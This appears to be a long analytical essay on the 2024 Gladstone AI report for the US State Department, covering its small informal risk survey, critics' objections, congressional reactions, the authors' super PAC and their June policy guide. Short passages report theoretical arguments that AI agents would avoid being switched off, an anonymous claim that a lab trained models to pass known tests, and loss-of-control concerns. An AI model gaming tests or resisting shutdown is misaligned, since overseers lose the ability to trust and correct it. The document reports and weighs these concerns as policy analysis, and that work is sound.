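In the launch thread that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, Edouard Harris wrote that the team had "quietly polled a handful of frontier AI researchers" in December 2023. TheStreet found a later post on X, presumably also his, that gave the number as "5-10". The estimates, which ranged from 4% to 20%, therefore came from ten people at most, although Gladstone had interviewed more than 200 for the report. Gladstone called the estimates informal and probably biased.

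Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, declined to comment on the report when VentureBeat asked, but said that a post "sums my take up". VentureBeat took this as a complaint that the survey was unscientific. Someone else commented under the post that "you could get more representative data than this with a twitter poll".

The way Gladstone chose its respondents weakens its survey more than their small number does. It asked its own contacts, who were probably more worried than most, and adding a hundred more respondents in the same way would not have helped. A Twitter poll would not be a random sample either, and nobody could tell which voters worked at a frontier laboratory. A small random sample would have been more informative. If Gladstone had picked five frontier researchers at random, the range of their answers would miss the median view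 of all such researchers only if all five fell on the same side of it, which happens 2 × (1/2)⁵ of the time, or about 6%. With ten people, the chance is 0.2%.

The later post on X also claimed that the 20% was "slightly more anomalous" but that people working on the most advanced systems "gave higher numbers in every case". That might mean that the people who know the most are the most afraid. It could also be chance. If two of five respondents worked on such systems, they would give the two highest answers one time in ten by luck alone. People who expect AI to become very powerful may also be keener to work on the most advanced systems.

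It is also unclear what the respondents were estimating. According to Edouard Harris's thread, the question was about the chance that "we end up on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome" during 2024. CNN's version concerns an incident with irreversible effects. The two differ, because a researcher could easily think that some company would make a fatal decision in 2024 and that the disaster would come ten years later. Zvi also criticized "global and irreversible" as vague, because election results can be both, and he wondered whether an AI campaign that swung the White House would count. He thought odds this high would "make no sense" for extinction. For a catastrophe as Anthropic defines it (in his summary, at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage), his own estimate was at the low end of the range.

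A comparison with Geoffrey Hinton's estimate suggests that the respondents had something milder than extinction in mind. According to Egan, Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google in 2023 to speak about its dangers, gave a 10% chance of human extinction from AI within three decades. The lowest estimate among Gladstone's respondents, 4% for 2024, would add up to about 71% over thirty years if the risk stayed constant. So unless that respondent was far more pessimistic than Hinton, or thought 2024 unusually dangerous, the two were talking about different events.

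Better survey evidence was available. Katja Grace and colleagues had surveyed thousands of AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). A forum query, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024*, gives the researchers' median answer as about 5% for extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Only about 15% of those contacted replied, so this survey may also over-represent worried researchers, but its method and response rate were published. The 5% figure has no one-year deadline, so it does not confirm Gladstone's 4%.

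No widely recognised AI incident of the kind CNN described occurred in 2024, but this is only weak evidence against the estimates. An estimate of 4% implies a 96% chance of a year without one, and even 20% implies an 80% chance. The lack of an incident cannot settle Harris's version of the question, because the world could have started down a path to catastrophe in 2024 without anyone noticing.

In its companion survey, Gladstone AI draws on a handful of interviews to report that some frontier researchers feared that systems built in the next 12 to 36 months might carry out catastrophic malware attacks or help design bioweapons. The interviews can show that this fear existed inside the laboratories, but not how common it was or how likely the feared outcomes were.

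### Anecdotes and theory

Zvi had a similar complaint about the stories from inside the laboratories, though he believed them. In one, staff had a running joke that their security was so poor that they did more for the AI programmes of America's adversaries than the adversaries did. In another, a laboratory ran tests without monitoring or controls on newly improved AI agents whose abilities it did not understand well.

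He wrote that a sceptic could reasonably assume the most alarming quotations came from the three most worried people out of 200. He wanted to know what share of those interviewed thought their laboratory was unprepared. Gladstone could have published that figure without exposing anyone, and it would have done more for the report's credibility than another frightening quotation.

He also found the warnings about theft slightly puzzling, and wondered why no stolen model had turned up if attempts to steal one would probably succeed. He guessed that nobody had yet made a serious attempt, perhaps because thieves were waiting for more valuable models.

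On loss of control, TheStreet objected that the authors claimed to have evidence but did not explore it. The companion survey does refer to "a significant body of evidence" about systems above some level of capability, although the action plan admits that its case rests on theory. These statements are compatible if the evidence is indirect, and much of it is. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Harris and colleagues cite, proves that in a broad class of simplified decision problems, most goals make it worthwhile to keep options open, which often includes avoiding being switched off. But the theorem is about agents that choose perfectly, and it does not establish whether training real models produces anything like them.

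TheStreet also quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House adviser, as saying "There's no science in X risk", meaning the risk of extinction. He had said this the year before, about the subject as a whole. His standard is hard to meet for a system that nobody has built. An argument from theory can still justify precautions, but it is a poor basis for putting a percentage on the risk.

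### Effective altruism

Other critics criticized the report's authors. Effective altruism is a movement that encourages people to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can, and its donors fund much of the work on AI risk. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the movement to the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. By 2024 the label embarrassed many people because Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's biggest benefactors and the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had been convicted of fraud.

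Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, drew attention to a remark Edouard Harris had made on LessWrong, a community blog where people discuss AI risk. VentureBeat reported that he had called the paperclip maximizer "a very deep and interesting question". The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and, having no other goal, turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The remark shows that Harris took the puzzle seriously, but not that he expected anything like it to happen or that he belonged to a movement.

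The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* made the fullest case against the report's credibility. It cited Harris's years on LessWrong and his past collaboration with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is among the most pessimistic writers on AI. It also described a "striking resemblance" between the report and the effective altruism movement's proposals. The article acknowledged that the nature of Harris's work with the institute was unclear, and he had not answered a request to explain it. It called LessWrong an effective altruist forum, which is imprecise because effective altruists have their own forum and LessWrong grew out of an overlapping community of self-described rationalists.

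The Daily Beast mentions Harris's denial only in passing, as his "insistence" that he is not an effective altruist, and does not say where he made it. It concludes that he "at least shares many of the movement's views", a much milder claim than a headline about infiltration, and probably true of his views on AI. Zvi, who writes for the same community, thought the report's ideas lined up well with those on LessWrong. He added that the movement had not funded Gladstone and had no links to it, but did not say how he knew.

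Jeremie Harris had already told VentureBeat that Gladstone had taken no outside funding and had no affiliation with "any organizations with a vested interest in the outcome of our assessment". He presumably meant money from investors and donors, since the State Department had paid for the report. The Daily Beast offered no evidence of a payment that would contradict him, but it suggested that the report had also served to promote Beall's super PAC, which launched the same day.

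If Edouard Harris shared the movement's outlook, readers would have more reason to doubt the parts of the report that depend on his team's judgment, such as the choice of whom to interview and which anonymous remarks to print, and the 4% to 20% range. But other parts can be checked independently. Anyone with the weights of an open model can test whether a little extra training removes its safeguards, and anyone can redo the arithmetic behind the compute cap. Critics' claims should be judged the same way. Gomez ran a company that trained large models and might have needed a licence under Gladstone's plan, but the survey's flaws are real whatever his motives.

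### Open-source AI and present harms

William Falcon, chief executive of the open-source development platform Lightning AI, wrote on X that, according to TIME, open-source AI would cause an extinction-level event. He called this a "very silly claim" and said that closed-source AI was more likely to cause one. TIME's exclusive had described a threat from advanced AI in general, not open-source AI in particular, and had listed a ban on publishing model weights among the proposed remedies.

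Falcon was also closer to Gladstone's position than he seems to have realised. Gladstone thought a loss of control would most likely begin with whoever trains the most powerful system, and in early 2024 the companies training such systems mostly kept their weights private. Gladstone wanted to license those companies as well. Its separate case against publishing weights was that a published model can be misused and cannot be recalled, which Falcon's post does not address. A stronger defence of open models would be that outside researchers can find flaws in a model they can inspect, and that a ban would leave a few firms in control of a powerful technology.

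TheStreet's own main objection was that the report rests on AGI, which does not exist, while ignoring the harm that AI already does. The charge that it ignores present harm is a little unfair. According to Zvi's section-by-section account, the report calls other risks important but outside its scope, and it answers the charge of distraction by saying that the government should deal with present and catastrophic risks in proportion to the threat. A reader may still think the report got the proportion wrong.

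David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, gave TheStreet a more mixed assessment. "Certainly there's a lot of hype," he said, "but there's also a lot of real-world threats." He liked the proposal to protect the AI supply chain and thought the five lines of effort offered good ways forward. He also called for attention to algorithmic bias, deepfakes and the problems of self-driving cars. He doubted that any government could reverse the spread of AI, and thought international rules of this kind would be among the hardest to create.

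Bader believed that AGI was a long way off and that "we do have some time to think about it". If he was right, the plan is much less urgent. Better security at the laboratories and training for officials would still be worthwhile because they guard against theft and misuse of existing models, but a ban on training larger models would be much harder to justify. The interview does not include his opinion of the ban, so his praise for the plan's general direction may not extend to its most drastic part.

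Some responses were more favorable. Control AI, a non-profit group, found it "heartening to see this taken seriously at the highest levels". This overstated what the State Department had done, which was to commission a study. Ed Newton-Rex, chief executive of the non-profit Fairly Trained, called the report "extremely important" for urging the government to act fast.

### What a sympathetic reader disputed

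Zvi published his long review on 21 March 2024. He agreed with most of the report's account of the danger and praised it for offering a concrete, detailed plan. But he thought it failed to persuade an informed sceptic, because it mostly repeated known arguments and presented its new material, the interviews, unconvincingly. He thought it might help newcomers to the subject who would take it more seriously because the government had paid for it.

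He thought the report's analysis of loss of control was too narrow because it covered only what happens if developers fail to make an AI pursue the intended goals. He expected trouble even if they succeeded. Competing companies and governments would have reasons to hand more and more decisions to their machines, and people could lose control without anyone making a technical mistake.

He also wrote that the report left out the best arguments against regulation, which are that governments often write bad rules and that large companies learn to use regulators to their own advantage. He believed the case for acting survived both objections, but he wanted the report to argue this.

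He objected mainly to the numbers in the example of a tiered licensing system. He called tiers the only sane way to organise such a system but proposed much higher thresholds between them.

| Boundary, in training operations | Gladstone's example | Zvi's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Start of Tier 2 | 10²³ | 10²⁴ |
| Start of Tier 3 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁶ |
| Start of Tier 4, where training is banned | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁸ |

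He noted that Gladstone's limits would put GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and probably Anthropic's Claude 3 in Tier 4. The government would then have to withdraw these models or give their owners a permanent monopoly. He thought such rules would badly damage American competitiveness and drive development abroad, though mostly to Britain and other friendly countries rather than to China. He expected his own limits to do little harm to innovation except at the very top.

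Zvi accepted Edouard Harris's correction that the figures were only illustrations and said he was sad to have missed it. But he warned that readers would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway, and said that authors should pick examples they would actually adopt. That seems right, particularly for a plan that depends heavily on where the limit is set.

There is a case for a low limit, however, because algorithms keep improving and regulators may find it politically difficult to tighten a limit later. The limit in Gladstone's example is 10²⁵ operations, and the lowest ban Zvi would consider is a hundred times higher, at 10²⁷. If training became three times as efficient each year, a developer held to 10²⁵ operations could, in a little over four years, train a model that would take 10²⁷ today. A regulator who fears models of that capability might therefore start with a lower limit, even though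 that would ban systems that have so far done no great harm.

Zvi also thought that restricting research that makes training more efficient went too far. The report's examples of such research include FlashAttention, a widely used method for speeding up language models. He expected the fallback, voluntary compliance, to fail because the leading companies would not pause without stronger evidence. He also found no explanation of why China would sign a treaty that left the United States and its allies in control of the chip supply.

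### The charge of organised influence

In November 2025 the argument about effective altruism reached the White House. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Roytburg reported in Fortune that Sacks cited later research by Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traced much of their money to a few donors in or near effective altruism and put their total spending on extinction risk at more than $1 billion. She said the largest donor by far was Open Philanthropy, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's organisation.

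Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and also wanted the benefits of AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the donors' campaign cannot explain most of the distrust. Sacks also pointed to polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The countries differ in so many other ways that the gap is weak evidence of what the donors achieved.

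Sacks's theory fits Gladstone poorly. It concerns grants from a few rich donors, but the only known payment for the Gladstone report came from the State Department. Roytburg's article does not mention the report, and a search found no instance of Sacks applying the theory to it.

The search found no member of Congress doing so either. The Daily Beast noted that some Democrats and Republicans had demanded more transparency about effective altruism's influence in Washington, but they were concerned about the movement's links to the government's new AI Safety Institute and to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had helped shape President Biden's executive order.

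## What members of Congress and their staff said about the report

A search found no member of Congress, congressional aide or outside witness who cited the Gladstone report by name in a hearing or letter, and none who dismissed it by name. The closest thing to a public reaction is in *Senate chairman says Congress ‘hardly up to the challenge’ of regulating AI*, for which the American news outlet Straight Arrow News interviewed three senators soon after the report was published. It reported that several members thought the proposals were viable, but it quoted no one endorsing or rejecting a specific recommendation.

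### Three senators and the word "viable"

The article is undated. It calls the report "newly released" and credits TIME with publishing it first, so it appeared on or after 11 March 2024. It also describes the Senate's AI working group as still trying to pass major legislation that year, so it probably appeared before the group issued its roadmap in May.

SAN said the State Department had commissioned the report, but it did not name Gladstone or mention the disclaimer. It listed three proposals: the compute cap, the ban on publishing model weights and tighter controls on AI chips. It then wrote, "Multiple members of Congress said those ideas sound viable," but did not name the members or include the questions it had asked them.

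Those measures are among the most drastic in the plan, so support from several members would have been remarkable. The list did not include licensing, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already put into their own framework. "Viable" could mean either that the measures would work if Congress passed them or that Congress might pass them, and Hawley plainly did not believe the second.

Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, said, "I'm not an expert in the area and that's one of the problems." He thought the committees responsible for AI lacked the knowledge and information for the job, and he expected it to be a long time before they were ready. His remarks could equally support Gladstone's proposal that the executive branch start without waiting for Congress or a decision to leave the industry alone until senators understand it better. He did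 not say which he preferred.

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, predicted that no AI bill would reach the Senate floor if the large technology companies opposed it. He said both parties were "bought and paid for by these corporations".

Later events only partly support him. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, which would regulate social media companies, so those companies could not stop every bill they disliked from reaching a vote. Two bills on AI in elections stalled after clearing a committee. But Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat who had sponsored both, blamed the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, and said many online platforms supported her bill on deepfakes.

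Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said that Ukrainians were finding AI components in Russian weapons and that the United States was "falling behind in AI technology, particularly in defense uses". He did not mention chip controls, the most relevant of the three proposals to this concern. A senator worried about falling behind might also hesitate to limit the size of American training runs, but the quotation does not show whether Blumenthal had considered that.

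SAN doesn't quote any of the three as calling the report the government's view or saying he had read it. It may have described the proposals to them in a corridor and recorded whatever they said about AI. Its summary may be accurate, since reporters often leave out the least interesting answers, but "sounds viable" is a weak commitment from a politician hearing an idea for the first time.

### Ten days after the launch

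On 21 March 2024 a House Oversight subcommittee met to discuss President Biden's executive order on AI. The transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), shows that neither the chairwoman, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, nor the senior Democrat, Gerald Connolly of Virginia, mentioned the Gladstone report in their opening statements. Connolly did mention a hearing from the week before, when Gladstone launched the report, but that hearing was about deepfakes.

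Mace challenged the legal authority that Gladstone hoped to use for its first safeguards. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, one of the statutes Gladstone had in mind, and Mace called this use of it "quite frankly, illegal". She cited a letter from twenty state attorneys general, who argued that the law allows the government to promote production but not to act as a gatekeeper for a new technology.

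Mace's biggest security concern was that the United States would lose its lead in AI to China. Gladstone feared that foreign spies would steal models from poorly defended companies, while Mace feared that they would steal secrets from the government once companies had to hand over their test results. She borrowed a phrase from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who had warned that the reporting rules could create a "target list" for an adversary. Both fears could be justified, since companies and the government could both have poor security, but Mace's is an argument against giving a new agency a large store of confidential data.

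Connolly defended the order and wanted Congress to do more. One witness, Adam Thierer of the free-market think tank R Street Institute, asked Congress to rely on existing agencies rather than build "an entirely new regulatory superstructure for AI". This comes close to rejecting the agency at the centre of Gladstone's plan, but it applies equally to Hawley and Blumenthal's plan.

### A letter that cited another State Department study

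Four senators wrote to Schumer's group on 16 April 2024, five weeks after the launch, asking it to include catastrophic risks in its plan. They were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and independent Angus King of Maine. They were concerned that AI could help people make biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons, which is most of what Gladstone called weaponization. The letter, which Senator Reed's office (2024) published, has 28 source notes, none of which refers to Gladstone.

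One note does cite the State Department. The senators listed the department among the bodies that "have underscored that advanced AI poses risks to U.S. national security", and cited the 2023 report by its International Security Advisory Board as their source. That report carries a disclaimer as firm as Gladstone's, but the senators still attributed its view to the department. So Gladstone's disclaimer would not necessarily have kept these offices from using its report or presenting it as the government's opinion.

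Timing better explains the omission. The notes show that the drafters last checked most of their online sources in February 2024, before Gladstone published anything. The offices had time to add a source in March or April, but they already had plenty of evidence on weapons. They cited testimony from the Argonne National Laboratory, warnings from the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, a British government paper, and studies by the RAND Corporation and several universities.

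The senators proposed that developers meet cybersecurity standards so that nobody could steal or leak a powerful model. They gave no source for this danger, perhaps because they thought it obvious. This is the part of their proposal to which Gladstone's interviews would have added the most.

Romney was still pursuing the subject in June, after Schumer's group had issued its roadmap. In Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), he complained that the United States had taken no regulatory action to restrict uses of AI that could have "existential" or other serious consequences. Roll Call reported that a handful of lawmakers planned to press the issue because the roadmap had largely avoided it.

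### The insiders' hearing

On 17 September 2024, six months after the launch, Blumenthal presided over a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing that covered many of the same topics as Gladstone's interviews, but with named witnesses under oath (*Oversight of AI*, 2024). The witnesses were Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board; William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff; Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher; and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta and is not one of Gladstone's authors.

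Nobody mentioned Gladstone or its study for the State Department in the full exchange reproduced in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024). Toner and Saunders did not mention them in their written statements either.

Gladstone had reported that many technical staff privately doubted their employers could stop a determined thief. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), the former OpenAI engineer wrote that for long periods, weaknesses in the company's systems would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Gladstone's report never included an accusation by a named person against a named company. However, Saunders was describing theft by employees, and a company that is vulnerable to its own staff may still be able to keep outsiders out.

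One of Gladstone's sources believed that a laboratory was training its models to pass known tests, whereas the witnesses described testing that came second to release dates. Saunders wrote that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing, and he told the senators that it often promised customers a release date before deciding how much safety work would fit. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) wrote "Imagine if rocket launches were planned the same way" to make the same point about the industry.

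Toner gave the senators an example the press had already reported. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint board to approve releases, and Microsoft made GPT-4 available to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. This supports the complaint that companies rush, but not the charge that any of them cheated on a test, for which the only source is still one anonymous expert cited by Gladstone.

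**Loss of control.** Saunders wrote that nobody knew how to ensure that an AGI would be safe and controlled. OpenAI had given that problem to its Superalignment team, whose creation Gladstone had cited, but the team no longer existed by the time of the hearing. Saunders said its leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal invited predictions about human-level AI. Saunders put the odds that a potentially catastrophic system would arrive in the next three years or so at 10% or more, and said that many people at OpenAI talked in similar terms. If the risk were the same each year, 10% over three years would be about 3.5% a year, slightly below the lowest estimate Gladstone had collected for 2024. Saunders was describing a system that *could* cause a catastrophe, which is more likely than the catastrophe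 itself. His figure is as informal as Gladstone's, but the senators knew who had given it and could question him.

The hearing also helps explain why Gladstone's sources wanted anonymity. Saunders told the senators that departing OpenAI employees would lose their shares unless they signed a promise not to criticise the company or reveal that they had signed it. He attached to his testimony an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with regulators and an independent organisation. Toner said existing whistleblower laws might not protect such people, because much of what worried them was legal. Jeremie Harris had called Gladstone a clearing house for worried researchers, and the testimony suggests they had few other places to raise their concerns.

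The testimony makes Gladstone's account of poor security more believable, but the two may not be fully independent. Gladstone interviewed people at the leading laboratories until early 2024, and Saunders left OpenAI that February. Gladstone withheld its sources' names, so outsiders cannot rule out that one of the Senate's witnesses was also a source for the report. If so, the two accounts would agree partly because they came from the same person.

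### The same proposals without the report

Gladstone's ideas came up repeatedly that afternoon, but the senators and witnesses credited them to other people. Durbin returned to the worry he had described to SAN, asking how the government could regulate an industry without a team to match it. Mitchell thought the government could hire the experts but said that large companies were offering pay packages worth a million dollars. Toner said she knew several people who wanted to work for the government and called its hiring process "impossible".

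John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked what good licensing would do. David Evan Harris, whose model was Hawley and Blumenthal's framework, compared licensing to the rules for lawyers and doctors, who can no longer practise if they break their profession's code. Kennedy concluded that enforcing such a code would require a new agency, which is roughly what Gladstone had proposed, but he did not say whether he wanted one.

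Harris made one of Gladstone's main arguments about publishing model weights, saying of models released this way, "You never get them back." His own example was Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the image generators whose training data Stanford researchers had found to include known pictures of child sexual abuse. Harris said the company Runway had recently removed its copy, but other copies and variants were still on the websites Hugging Face and Civitai, and people had since uploaded dozens more.

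This had already happened, so it is better evidence than anything in Gladstone's report that a published model cannot be recalled. Harris drew a milder conclusion from it than Gladstone did. He wanted Congress not to exempt open models from future AI laws, whereas Gladstone wanted the government to consider making it a crime to publish powerful models. Mitchell, who worked at Hugging Face but was speaking for herself, preferred a range of options between open and closed, such as requiring users to identify themselves or complete training first.

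The studies that participants put into the record were mostly about harm that had already happened. Blumenthal added the Stanford research and a survey by Thorn, a group that fights child exploitation. One in ten preteens and teenagers in the survey said friends or classmates had used AI to make sexual images of other children. Harris supplied a report by the group Free Press on cuts to safety teams at social media companies, and another by the research firm Graphika on apps that undress people in photographs.

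On catastrophic risk, the witnesses relied on their own experience and prominent people's public statements. Toner cited a paper in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. She also quoted Dario Amodei, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10% to 25%, and Sam Altman, who described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". Her main theme was the gap between what AI companies believed in private and what policymakers assumed, which Gladstone had also set out to document. The chief executives' statements were more useful to her than anonymous interviews would have been, because no company could dismiss them as gossip.

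### What the silence leaves open

None of these records mentions the report, and none shows that an office considered it and rejected it. The search covered the September transcript, the written testimony of Toner and Saunders, the April letter, the opening statements at the March hearing, and press coverage and web pages that mention Gladstone alongside congressional hearings or letters. It did not cover the Congressional Record, Congressional Research Service reports, or the written questions that senators send to witnesses after a hearing, any of which could cite the report.

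Staff opinions of the report are harder to trace than members' opinions. A search found no published interview or memo in which a congressional aide assessed it, but aides seldom speak on the record, and the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress. An aide could have read the full 247-page report, or heard about it from Gladstone AI, and used it to draft questions without leaving a public record.

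Even an aide who admired the report would have had good reasons to cite something else, because the full text was harder to get than the summary, its most striking evidence was anonymous, and its best-known proposal had little chance of passing. The lack of citations is therefore weak evidence about who read the report. It is stronger evidence that the report did not become a standard reference in public debate, because the September hearing would have been a natural place to cite it.

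### The sources members cited in 2026

By 2026, members who warned of catastrophe were pointing to the AI companies themselves. At a House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable on 16 April, many members worried aloud about Anthropic's announcement that it was restricting its Mythos model to selected customers because of the model's apparent ability to defeat ordinary cybersecurity. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Mark Beall, who co-wrote the Gladstone report, took part for another organisation, but *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), the news story about the event carried by Newsday and also available from Rep. Dave Min's office, does not mention the report. Hawley, who had talked to SAN in 2024 about what technology companies would allow, said of AI, "It's here," in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol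 Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026), and called again for legislation. In September 2026, as the researcher Jacob Coxon and other insiders warned that AI could wipe out humanity, Common Dreams quoted Senator Bernie Sanders saying that the people building the technology "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity".

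## How the authors took the report to Congress

Members of Congress said little in public about the Gladstone report, but its authors promoted it to them. Mark Beall left the firm to start a political committee that would campaign for an AI safety law during the 2024 election. Jeremie and Edouard Harris stayed and wrote legislators a guide to the plan. In 2025 the brothers published another long report, and Beall testified to a House committee, where he talked far more about China than about licences.

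### Americans for AI Safety

Beall and Brendan Steinhauser launched a super PAC, Americans for AI Safety, on 11 March 2024, the day Gladstone published its report. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Beall told VentureBeat that to his knowledge it was the first one devoted to AI safety. Steinhauser was a Republican consultant who had worked on school choice and with the early Tea Party movement. Beall stressed that the committee was bipartisan and that Steinhauser had built coalitions across party lines on education and criminal justice.

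The group told TIME that it wanted to make AI safety a key issue in the 2024 elections and see a safety law pass by the end of that year. It planned a national voter education campaign and hoped to raise millions of dollars. Beall said it had secured its first investments, but the group did not disclose its funding commitments.

People elected in November 2024 would take their seats in January 2025, after the deadline, so the PAC could not get its law passed by replacing members who opposed it. It had to convince sitting members that their voters cared, and it had less than eight months before election day to do that.

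Beall said a vast majority of Americans were worried about catastrophic risks from AI. VentureBeat's reporter doubted this and suggested that many were also worried about deepfakes and election disinformation. Polling by the AI Policy Institute gave Beall some support. According to TIME, more than 80% of the public believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, and 77% of voters wanted the government to do more to regulate it, though people with these opinions might still vote based on other issues, such as grocery prices.

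The report and the PAC launched on the same day, which led The Daily Beast to write that the taxpayer-funded report "appears to have doubled as a promotional effort" for the PAC. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that he was delighted for Beall, but that the PAC was entirely independent of Gladstone and that the firm had no part in choosing the PAC's launch date.

The accusation and the reply could both be right. Harris denied that Gladstone had helped choose the PAC's launch date, but he did not say the timing was a coincidence, and it probably wasn't. Beall had co-written the report and was still Gladstone's chief executive in January, and his group supplied a statement for TIME's exclusive. He was well placed to know when the report was coming out and had good reason to launch the PAC alongside it.

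The Daily Beast offered no evidence that any of the State Department's money went to the PAC, and the department had asked for the study in October 2022, seventeen months before the PAC launched. The better reason for concern is that Beall helped write advice to Congress, in what was supposed to be neutral technical analysis, shortly before he began raising money to get Congress to act. The report's title page lists him as an author but doesn't mention his plans, which he may not have had when he did most of the work.

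Beall, who had co-written the paper, told VentureBeat that Gladstone "did a great service with its academic paper" and that "now, the real work begins". By this he meant getting Congress to pass a first law that pointed towards a "flexible, long-term approach". Edouard Harris had also argued for flexibility, explaining in a comment on Zvi's review that the team wanted to give the regulator broad power to set rules because the field was changing so quickly. In the remarks VentureBeat published, Beall did not say whether the first law should create a regulator.

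The PAC does not seem to have been a major spender in the election. The Federal Election Commission's *PAC Table 3a* (2025) ranks super PACs by their independent expenditures in 2023 and 2024, meaning money spent on urging people to vote for or against particular candidates. Americans for AI Safety is not among the committees that reported about $256,000 or more, though it may have registered under another name.

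Americans for AI Safety could still have raised a substantial sum. Voter education does not count as an independent expenditure if it does not tell people how to vote, and a committee can raise a lot of money while reporting few independent expenditures. Turnout for America, for example, received $45.7 million and reported only $2.1 million in independent expenditures. A search did not establish how much Americans for AI Safety raised, who its donors were or what became of it.

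Fairshake, a super PAC backed by the cryptocurrency industry, shows how much it cost another technology lobby to get noticed that year. It received $260.1 million, according to the FEC. Together with its affiliates Defend American Jobs and Protect Progress, it reported about $133 million in independent expenditures. Even if Beall had raised $5 million, Fairshake would have had about fifty times as much. The law he wanted had not passed by the end of 2024.

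### The guide for Congress

On 6 June 2024 Gladstone AI released its *National Security Policy Guide for Congress*, the first part of a series called "Safety Forward". The firm said it had distilled the guide from the State Department report. Schumer's group had issued its roadmap, the Senate's main AI document, about three weeks earlier, so the guide came too late to influence it, but committees were still writing their own bills.

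Gladstone's main complaint was that companies train a powerful model first and then test whether it is dangerous, an order it called "backwards". The Deep View's newsletter article *Gladstone AI presents a policy guide for Congress* added that developers often learn what a model can do only after releasing it, and gave Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, as an example. Gladstone wanted developers of the most powerful systems to build "a clear and compelling safety case" before developing them.

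A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, where they can work out much of a reactor's behaviour from known physics before construction begins. AI developers have no equivalent theory. They can estimate from smaller models how well a larger one will predict text, but find it much harder to forecast which abilities it will acquire. A safety case written before training would therefore have to rely on other evidence, such as tests of slightly smaller models, security against theft, and a plan to stop training if interim tests go badly.

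This might be enough for a model only a little larger than its predecessors. But Gladstone AI wanted developers to show a model's safety and security properties "with high confidence", which may be impossible for a much larger model. The requirement would then work as a ban on training, even if Congress put no number in the law. Someone who shares Gladstone's fears would argue that nobody should build a system that can't be shown to be safe. An opponent would argue that this halts an industry over a danger that, as Gladstone had admitted in March, is supported mostly by theoretical evidence. In practice, the requirement's effect would depend on what a regulator accepted as high confidence.

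The company also asked for tiered licensing that would cover hardware providers and data-centre operators as well as model developers. This would make cheating harder, because a developer trying to hide a large training run from the regulator would still need thousands of chips and a data centre to house them, and a licensed operator would risk its licence by not reporting the run.

The liability rules would cover accidents, reckless development and deliberate misuse. Deliberate misuse is the hardest to write into law because the culprit is usually a customer or a thief rather than the developer. Gladstone did not specify in its announcement how much the developer should pay in such cases.

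Whistleblowing may have been so prominent in the guide because current and former employees of AI companies had published an open letter two days before its release. William Saunders later attached that letter to his Senate testimony. When the guide came out, Jeremie Harris described Gladstone's investigation as the first to collect reports from "whistleblowers" at the leading laboratories. The term was a little generous, since these people had talked anonymously to a consultancy and some had described bad habits that broke no law. Whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, so Gladstone's proposals depended on one another. Licensing would create legal requirements that a company could violate, and an employee who reported a violation would then have a stronger claim to protection.

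Finally, Gladstone AI asked Congress to hold public hearings on licensing and liability, and to examine the limits of current model evaluations. This was the easiest request to grant, since a committee can hold a hearing without passing legislation. Richard Blumenthal's hearing that September covered many of the same topics, but nothing in the record connects it to the guide.

Gladstone's announcement and The Deep View's summary allow a comparison with the March report.

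| Proposal | March report | June guide, in the two summaries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Congress bans training above a limit | No mention | Unclear |
| Proof of safety | The agency raises the cap as evidence of safety builds up | Developers make their case before development | Recast, and possibly stricter |
| Licensing | Licences to train and deploy large models | Tiered licences for developers, hardware providers and data centres | Kept |
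| New regulator | Frontier AI Systems Administration | A dedicated regulatory body | Kept |
| Civil liability | A duty of care for developers | Liability for accidents, recklessness and misuse | Kept |
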